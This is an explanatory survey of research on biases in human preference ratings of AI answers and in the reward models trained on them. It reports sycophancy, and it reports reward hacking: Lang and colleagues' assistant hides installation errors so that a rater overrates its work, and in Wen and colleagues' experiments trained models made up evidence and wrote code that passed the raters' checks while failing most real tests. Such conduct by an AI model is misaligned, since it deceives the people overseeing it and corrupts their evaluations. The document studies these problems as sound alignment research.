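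Some answers make no checkable claims, perhaps because the model declined to answer. Arena never penalises this.

| Checkable claims in the pair | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | The higher average wins |
| Only one answer makes some, and they are true overall | Tie |
| Only one answer makes some, and they are false overall | The answer that makes them loses |
| Neither answer makes any | No result, but the user's vote still counts |

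To combine the two kinds of evidence, Arena looks for the single set of ratings that best fits both the votes and the factuality results:

total loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality results

The default weight w is 25%. At 100%, a model that never said anything checkable would never lose a factuality comparison. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason to keep votes in the ranking.

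The audit covered more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true. Models that people preferred also tended to be more factual, but the correlation was weak, and most of the top models lost points when factual accuracy counted for more. Nearly all developers' models became more popular over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models also became steadily more factual.

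The weak correlation compares models' overall ratings, not individual votes, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers. If the models differed little in factuality, the correlation would be weak even with careful voters. The two ratings also measure different things. A refusal contains no false claims but rarely wins a vote, and a long answer may win because it is useful, even if it contains more errors.

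The scoring method also has weaknesses. It weights every claim equally, so a wrong drug dose counts no more than a wrong founding date. It also rewards padding. If an answer makes five claims and one is false, it is 80% true, and adding five true but trivial claims raises this to 90%. Because Arena skips claims that it can't check online, an answer could win with accurate background facts and a bad conclusion. Arena calls the checking "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what people find useful.

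The agents can also make mistakes. Arena counts a claim as true if credible online sources support it, so an error common to those sources can go undetected. Adjusting the probabilities improves calibration, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents can tell true claims from false ones. Arena also reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Fact-checking may be less vulnerable to this bias than judging preferences, but an agent could still miss a factual error that it and the model it is checking both tend to make.

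### Citations that don't support the claim

Search Arena, a separate section of the site, compares models that search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the section's first seven weeks. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimated a coefficient for each feature. A positive coefficient means answers with more of the feature won more often.

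| Feature | Coefficient | Votes for an answer with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, on factual lookups only | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

The last column converts the coefficients with the sigmoid function, on the usual assumption that each stands for a difference of one standard deviation.

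Irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Many would be hard to spot without opening the cited page, because the source covered a related topic or the claim differed only slightly from what the source said. Links helped people judge answers in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, but those links were all real and relevant, which is not guaranteed in Search Arena.

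Miroyan and colleagues found that citations contradicting the claims they were attached to had no significant effect on votes, positive or negative. This analysis covered only about 800 conversations, and an AI model labelled whether the citations supported the claims. If contradictions were rare, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate penalty from voters.

The type of source mattered less than the number of citations. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Wikipedia articles are often long and broad, and some of the losing answers cited them for questions about recent events, such as sports news, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that voters distrust Wikipedia.

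### Statistical control for style

In 2024 GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, reached the top three on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this to the model's heavy use of lists and line breaks, and to a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing too many requests. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, then tried to separate style from content by controlling for length and formatting. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that this changed the ranking.

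Their method, style control, adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length, headers, list items and bold text. For length, the difference is (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length), which the researchers then divide by its standard deviation. Each γ is a coefficient like those in the Search Arena table. The regression estimates the coefficients and the models' ratings together. It can separate the effects of style from the ratings because each model's style varies between answers, and even a wordy model sometimes writes the shorter answer.

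Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, with answers that are one standard deviation longer and otherwise similar in style. That win rate corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 points. Arena's 2024 coefficient for length was 0.249 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*). Subtracting it leaves 0.156 points, so the adjusted ratings predict that A would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. Arena has shown adjusted ratings by default since May 2025.

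The same method can correct for other influences. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these preferences.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested style control on 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, covering 116 models. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when each feature increased by one standard deviation. An 11% rise in the odds increases the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to only 52.6%.

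| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates mostly shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. A long answer usually has more lists and more bold text, so the regression divides the credit among them. In the full analysis, varied vocabulary was more strongly linked to winning (+16.8%) than any kind of formatting. Voters could only notice vocabulary by reading the text, so they were not just glancing at the layout.

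Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning the vote by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Voters may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but the new ranking did not match independent tests of ability more closely, as it should have if the adjustment had removed only bias. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, those scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The differences are within the margin of error, so the fully adjusted ranking may be no worse, but there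 is no evidence here that it is better.

### The case for trusting votes

Other evidence suggests that votes do track ability. For RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model. They compared the chatbots on benchmarks and in blind votes by visitors to an AI conference and an associated website. The chatbots' progress on 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with their unadjusted ratings from these votes. Ten chatbots are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but chance alone would rarely produce one above about 0.65.

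How closely scores matched people's ratings depended on the benchmark. The correlation was highest for two tests in which an AI judge rates chat answers (0.95 and 0.85), perhaps partly because AI judges and people rate similar styles highly. That doesn't explain the correlation of 0.77 for GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Scores on competition mathematics had no clear relationship with the ratings. The model that scored highest on one competition ranked eighth in the votes, probably because its long hidden reasoning often left users with a short or rushed answer.

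Longer answers won 72% of the decisive votes, and 81% when they were more than about seven times as long as their rivals. Voters often had good reason to choose them. The lowest-rated chatbot gave answers of under 150 characters about a fifth of the time, which is too short for many questions. (The project's second stage, in which the agents trained on these votes, belongs with the other training experiments.)

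Style can also make an answer better. Headers and lists help readers find what they need, and Arena argues that good communication is an essential part of a chat answer. In the quicksort example, the correct answer is longer because it explains when the method slows down. A voter who chose it for that explanation would look in the data like someone who prefers longer answers, and style control would remove some of the credit the model had earned.

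Voters also have an advantage over outside experts, since only they know what they wanted. When three experts judged 100 of Search Arena's comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. The user may have been mistaken in some of the disagreements, but in others the expert may have misunderstood the request. A user who asked for a quick overview can reasonably reject a more accurate answer that is too technical to use.

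Users may notice better information even when no citations point to it. Miroyan and colleagues ran one model with and without web search in Arena's ordinary chat section and hid the citations. Users showed no clear preference across all requests, but on factual lookups they significantly preferred the version that had searched. However, that version also gave more exact dates, names and statistics, and people can trust precise details without checking them.

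### Correlation and cause

None of these studies can show that a cue caused a vote. Bold text may win votes by itself, or better models may use more of it. In the French data, a model's average use of formatting correlated at 0.60 with its rating, which fits either explanation. Comparing answers from the same model doesn't solve the problem, because its longer and better-organised answers may also be its more complete ones. Fradkin and colleagues added a measure of accuracy to the regression, but not measures of relevance, completeness or clarity.

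The coefficients also depend on who votes and what they ask. In RSI Arena, the coefficient for bold text was 0.22 in the first round of voting and −0.01 in the second, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. The margins of error were wide, and both the models and the questions had changed between rounds. These figures are consistent with a preference for bold text that varies with the circumstances, but hard to reconcile with a fixed one.

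Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment in which the site randomly varies an answer's formatting but keeps its content the same. Because the site would assign the versions at random, any difference in votes would have to come from the formatting. The experiments on AI text have already tested length in a similar way, and a comparison site could run such a test with real users asking their own questions.

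To find out whether formatting misleads voters about facts, the site would also need gold labels marking which answers are correct. It could then show correct and incorrect answers in both plain and formatted versions, each against a rival answer whose format stays the same. Formatting helps voters recognise correct answers only if it adds more votes for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

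## Theory: why averaging and optimisation do not remove shared errors

A comparison site with millions of votes has very little random error in its rankings. But if an assertive tone sways most voters the same way, extra votes only measure that influence more precisely. Ratings from paid raters have the same problem, and training a model on them can make it worse.

### Guessing and following a cue

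A rater who can't tell which of two answers is correct can either guess or follow a cue. Guesses go wrong in different directions, so they mostly cancel out over many raters. Raters who follow the same cue tend to make the same mistakes.

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when majority voting improves accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If voters are each more likely to be wrong, and their mistakes are still independent, the majority's chance of being wrong rises towards certainty instead.

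In this invented example, raters know a little, so each is right 60% of the time on ordinary questions. On misleading questions, where the wrong answer sounds more assertive, this shared cue lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%. In the last column, 70% of the questions are ordinary and 30% are misleading.

| Number of raters | Majority right, ordinary questions | Majority right, misleading questions | Majority right, mixed questions |
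|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| 1,001 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 70% |

On the mixed questions, going from one rater to 101 raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, and another 900 raters raise it by about one more. However many raters are added, accuracy cannot exceed 70%, the share of questions on which the cue does no harm.

Having raters work alone doesn't remove shared errors. Secret voting stops voters from influencing each other, but they still err together if they all saw the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give the example of an innocent person's hair blown to a crime scene by the wind. They prove that as a jury with the same evidence grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because extra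 jurors correct only each other's misreadings of the evidence.

Unless they look up different sources, raters who all read the same answer are in much the same position as Dietrich and List's jurors, who all see the same evidence. The raters may do worse, because each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, which may not be true of a non-expert who judges by tone.

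In RLHF, few raters see the same pair, so most of the averaging happens when the reward model learns from many pairs. If half the raters know the subject and choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and the other half guess, 70% of all choices are correct. The reward model then scores the correct answer 0.85 points above the incorrect one, compared with 2.2 points if every rater knew the subject. The correct answer still scores higher, and more data will make the estimate of the gap more accurate.

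If the other half of the raters always choose the more assertive answer, and that answer is wrong, only 45% of choices are correct. The wrong answer now scores 0.2 points higher, and collecting more data of this kind will not correct the error.

### A reward for truth and tone

A reward model can reward correctness and still score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds 0.5 points if an answer is correct and 0.8 if it is assertive. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

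| Answer | Score | Predicted chance of beating a correct, hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and assertive | 1.3 | 69% |
| Wrong and assertive | 0.8 | 57% |
| Correct and hedged | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 38% |

When two answers have the same tone, the correct one wins 62% of the time. A developer who tested this reward model only on pairs with matching styles would conclude that it rewards correctness. An answer that is both correct and assertive gets the highest score, so training on this reward does not have to make a model less accurate. The effect on accuracy depends on whether correctness or assertiveness is easier to change.

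Reinforcement learning can often change a model's tone more easily than its accuracy. It can only make an answer more likely if the model already writes it at least occasionally. Suppose a model gets a hard question right once in a hundred attempts and sounds assertive in half of them. Ten attempts will almost certainly include both tones, but have only about a 10% chance of including a correct answer. An assertive tone also works on every question, whereas the model may have to learn each fact separately.

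The penalty for drifting from the earlier model does little to prevent this. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, the model can switch entirely to a kind of answer that the earlier model wrote once in a thousand attempts for a penalty of 0.02 × ln(1,000), or 0.14 points, which is much less than the 0.8 points gained from an assertive tone.

The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift their effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this to AI systems. In its mathematical model, a system with limited effort puts less than the ideal amount into qualities that the evaluation doesn't cover. Non-expert ratings may cover factual accuracy only where errors are easy to see.

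The effect of training also depends on how tone and truth are related in the model's existing answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a result by Shapira and colleagues on when training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. This depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the model's answers before training. To a first approximation, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than the others.

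The same calculation works for correctness. In the next table, half of the model's answers are assertive, half of all its answers are correct, and the scores are the same as in the example above.

| Assertive answers that are correct | Hedged answers that are correct | Average score, correct answers | Average score, wrong answers | First effect of training on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 | Rises |
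| 30% | 70% | 0.74 | 0.56 | Rises |
| 10% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.72 | Falls |

Accuracy falls only in the last row, where the model's assertive answers are nearly always wrong. Such a high error rate is plausible for hard questions, where an honest model would usually hedge, but not for easy ones.

Stronger training can reverse the effect. At its optimum, training with the drift penalty produces a model that gives each answer with a probability proportional to p_old × e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the last row, a β of 1 lowers accuracy from 50% to 47%, but a β of 0.1 raises it to 94%, because the model already writes a few answers that are both correct and assertive, and these score highest. If all its assertive answers were wrong, accuracy would start at 45% and the same β would lower it to 4%.

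These figures rest on the assumption that the reward model can identify any correct answer. Raters who can't check the facts won't have trained it to do so, which makes the favourable case less likely. Evidence from real models is also hard to interpret. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of it is observational, and it is often unclear whether the reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

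### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also make shared mistakes without being careless or irrational. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who reason sensibly from incomplete information. In one example, an AI assistant can try to install a software package on a user's computer, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can also add a command that hides error messages. If the package doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or hid a failure.

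Suppose that a successful installation is worth 4 points to the rater, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. On seeing no mention of the package, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at −0.5. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
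| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tries, with errors visible | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries, with errors hidden | −0.5 | 1.75 |

Training on this rater's choices would favour hiding errors, even though not trying is the best option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the AI's behaviour makes the rater overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, and so looks better. The term doesn't imply that the AI intends to deceive.

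The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a rater is too suspicious. In another example, the installer normally prints nothing when it succeeds, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print a long log, which corrects the rater's underestimate but which the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on such ratings must produce at least one of these two faults whenever the behaviour that looks best to raters differs from the behaviour that is best. Their proof makes several assumptions:

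- What the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.
- The rater estimates the value of each outcome from their beliefs, then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons and treats the rater as having seen everything.
- Training finds the behaviour with the highest possible reward.

Real raters are less consistent than this, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how large either fault will be. Both faults disappear in the unrealistic case of a rater who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about it.

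Something similar could happen with factual answers. A rater who reads a claim and a citation, but not the cited page, sees only part of the evidence. A model could inflate the apparent quality of an answer about quicksort by leaving out the lists on which the method slows down, or overjustify the answer by defending at length a point that nobody doubted.

### Ratings without an opinion

The raters discussed so far had reasons for their choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no real opinion to report. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

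Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. A rater may have no opinion, form one on the spot from whatever stands out, misunderstand the task, or have a genuine preference. They looked for signs of each in two public datasets in which people scored AI answers or the harmfulness of requests. When the same rater scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

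One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This rater probably had no opinion, so the scores were close to guesses. Another rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. That rater seems to have reacted to the wording, which is closer to following a cue.

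The inconsistency was partly systematic. Less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But the study has no gold labels for harm, so we can't tell whether the new verdicts were better. Raters who score nearly everything close to 100 have less room to contradict themselves, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

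Repeating questions can expose guessing, but it is much less useful for detecting when raters rely on a shared cue. A rater who always picks the more assertive answer will pick the same one each time a pair is shown. The common practice of discarding pairs on which raters disagree has the same weakness, because raters who follow the same cue agree with each other.

### Beliefs about the model

Raters' choices may also depend on how capable they think the AI is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then chose between pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously.

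People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The group that saw no introductory video did not differ significantly from either group. Only 138 of the 259 participants remained in the analysis, mostly because of failed attention checks, and the researchers used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

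A rater who misjudges an AI's ability can train it badly. In a computer simulation, an AI learned from a simulated rater's choices how to cross a grid with cliffs. When half the AI's moves were random, it scored −7.4 on average if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater assumed it never slipped, because the mistaken rater recommended paths too close to the cliff edges. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when 10% of moves were random, the AI did better with a rater who assumed none were.

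Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a rater misjudges the long-run value of an action by δ, the trained AI loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each future step relative to the one before. If δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 1 point. The proof covers only small, fully listed sets of situations and raters whose choices contain no random error, so it doesn't guarantee this limit for a language model.

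The same effect seems likely in factual judgements, though the study didn't test them. A rater who thinks a model is nearly always right has good reason to accept a claim they can't check. If many raters share an outdated or exaggerated idea of the model's reliability, their errors won't cancel out.

### What a correction needs to know

If developers know how raters go wrong, they can try to correct for it mathematically. One way is to give less weight to choices that probably reflect a bias, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose. They multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a weight, w, for each choice:

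P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w × (r(A) − r(B))), where w = sigmoid(k × (θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the weight drops below one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. A choice with a weight near zero barely changes the reward model. The judge evaluates the answer the rater chose as well as the question, so the method keeps the choices of people who avoided a common mistake.

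Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 well-known reasoning errors, such as anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information). They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A small model chose the correct answer 42% of the time before training on these raters' choices, under 2% after ordinary training on them, and 68% after training with the new weights.

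Giving every choice the same lower weight did not help, and neither did random weights. The correction worked only because it distinguished biased choices from sound ones. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

The method also needed some correct labels. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find which biases the judge consistently got backwards, and further labelled data to set θ and k. An AI judge can spot a textbook fallacy from the text alone, but it would need knowledge of cardiology to spot a rater's mistake about a cardiology answer, and with that knowledge it could mark the answer directly.

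Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling what raters believe they have seen. This covers raters who see everything but don't understand it. In their example, a rater approves a piece of code without noticing a security flaw. If the rater never notices a flaw in any of the code, the ratings can't show whether the rater dislikes flaws, and are even compatible with a reward for adding them. Including one more program, with a flaw that the rater does notice, can reveal whether the rater dislikes flaws.

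Suppose the rater gives 3 points to a working program with a hidden flaw and −2 to a similar program with an obvious one. A developer who knows that the rater missed the hidden flaw can work out that this rater gives 3 points for working code and subtracts 5 for a flaw, so the correct score for the first program is −2. A developer who doesn't know that the rater missed it sees two programs with the same features and contradictory ratings.

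This correction requires the developer to know even more, including which features matter to the rater, which of them each program has, and which of them the rater thinks it has. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify all this exactly. They show that a broader model of beliefs would also work if it can represent the rater's actual beliefs and values, and if the ratings leave only one possible reward. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of an AI model, but have not tested the idea.

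Correcting for a rater's beliefs may not be enough, even when those beliefs are known perfectly. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated versions of the installation examples. Ordinary training failed in all four, while corrected training found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the ratings were compatible with more than one set of values, and the assistant still hid its errors. More ratings of the same logs would not have helped, because the logs didn't contain the missing information.

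## Training experiments: do models learn to exploit raters?

In theory, training on flawed ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. To test this, researchers have to measure accuracy, raters' approval and the false positive rate before and after training. The last two need human raters, so few teams have measured all three. Wen and colleagues did, and other researchers have since disputed what their results mean.

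### More convincing wrong answers

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithm problem. The starting models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder that had already been trained to imitate good examples.

Wen and colleagues then trained three models separately with reinforcement learning. They trained one reading model against a reward model built from 8,525 human ratings of arguments about such texts, and another against a general reward model built from 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

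Afterwards, people judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronics students had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. The researchers had hired more people but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model. On the reading task at least, the remaining raters were limited more by time than by expertise.

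| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three rows. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, raters judging the trained model did worse than chance.

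A few gullible raters can't explain the results either, because error rates rose for 71% of raters in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third. The third figure comes from only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049). Raters also didn't stop trying. On the reading task they used their full three minutes both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

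After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more relevant and plausible. The trained version also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the starting model sometimes argued for one and ended up supporting the other. The trained programming model split its code into fewer functions, which made it harder to follow, and avoided some common mistakes that raters looked for first. In one example where both versions wrote incorrect programs, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

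Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. On the reading task, raters more often said they were unsure, because this training had not rewarded persuasive arguments.

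### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. During training, the reading model received fewer than 500 tokens of each text, although the average text has about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check the shortened texts, it judged that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full texts.

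The reward model had even less information. It saw the question, the two answers and the argument from the model being trained, but never the story. It therefore couldn't tell a true account of the story from an invented one, and could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. A model that can't find the answer can do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. They also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98% of the time.

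They then repaired the version that used the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model argue its case before choosing an answer. To test how much access to the full story mattered, they also ran an ablation that kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model.

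| Version | Stories | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | About 50%, from about 52% |
| Repaired, Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | 72%, from 49% |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Little better than guessing |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the ablation is strong evidence that the missing stories kept the model from becoming more accurate. The cause of the reward hacking, which Chandna and colleagues define as rising reward with falling accuracy, is less clear. They attribute it entirely to the missing information, but in their ablation it had already disappeared while the information was still missing. The newer model, the new instructions or some smaller fix must have been enough to remove it, and they did not test which.

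Their definition is also narrower than the original question. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50%, it may still be learning to persuade. Only human raters could establish whether the ablation model did so, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, partly because each repaired run took eight high-end processors about three days.

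They did inspect the programming code and found a milder version of the same problem. A length limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The limit also applied to the programs, which may have pushed the model towards the dense code that raters found hard to read.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the limits were deliberate, because human raters also work with limited information and can't check a long text in a few minutes. The team also pointed out that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on complete ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never explained these choices. (An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but the description of the experiment doesn't draw attention to it.)

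The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. A hurried or non-expert rater may well approve an argument without checking it, so a reward model that can't check arguments is a fair, if extreme, imitation of one. But the limits of human raters don't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the question. In ordinary use, a model often knows more than its rater and can earn approval by being right, which this model could rarely do.

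The original human results are still valid as measurements. People who had taken no part in the training accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to fool people if its reward depends on persuasion and it has no access to the facts, but much weaker evidence that standard RLHF, with the usual information available, has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible but expect that the reported effects are too large.

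### Inherited and added bias

A reward model can inherit a bias from raters or add one that they don't have. Better raters would help with an inherited bias, but fixing an added one may require changing the reward model or its training data.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two by showing people and reward models the same pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, so the feature was the main difference between them. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the choices of four reward models.

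The reward models disagreed with the majority on about 39% of pairs. Disagreement was lowest on lists, at about 15%. The models' bias toward lists looks mostly inherited from the training data, where if only one of two answers was structured as a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time.

Answers with jargon, by contrast, beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time in the training data. But the reward models chose jargon much more often than the people in the experiment did, and disagreed with them on more than half of the pairs. The same was true of vague answers.

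Part of this difference arises because choosing answers by their reward score can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong one in the finished model, even if the reward model has learned the preference correctly. If raters prefer the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time and the answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula puts their scores ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points, apart. But a reward model used to pick the better of two such answers will pick the one with jargon every time. Best-of-64 selection, like that in WebGPT, also picks the highest-scoring answer, and reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction.

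Inherited and added bias are also harder to tell apart than these comparisons suggest. The people in the experiment were not the ones whose choices trained the reward models. They also saw pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which made that feature easy to notice. A rater who rejects jargon when it is the only difference might still prefer the answer with jargon in an ordinary pair, where the answers differ in many other ways. In that case, some of the bias that appears to come from the reward model would have come from raters.

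The overall rates can mislead. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on 40.6% of individual pairs. If people choose flattery about half the time, random choices would differ from theirs on half of the pairs, so the reward models had learned little about when people prefer flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of the five features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 17 points for jargon. For lists and flattery, where the reward models had not been more biased than people, disagreement rose by about four or five points. Removing a preference that people share makes a reward model agree with its raters less. That may be right if the preference is a mistake, but comparing the model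 with people can't show whether it is.

### The preferences of newer reward models

Answer length was an early concern. In 2023 Singhal and colleagues trained a language model with a reward model built from votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. According to Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write longer but worse answers. Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward length, with mixed success.

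Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be made longer and stay correct. They paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with either a short correct answer (about 170 words) or a padded version of it (about 480). The oldest reward model chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was short, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

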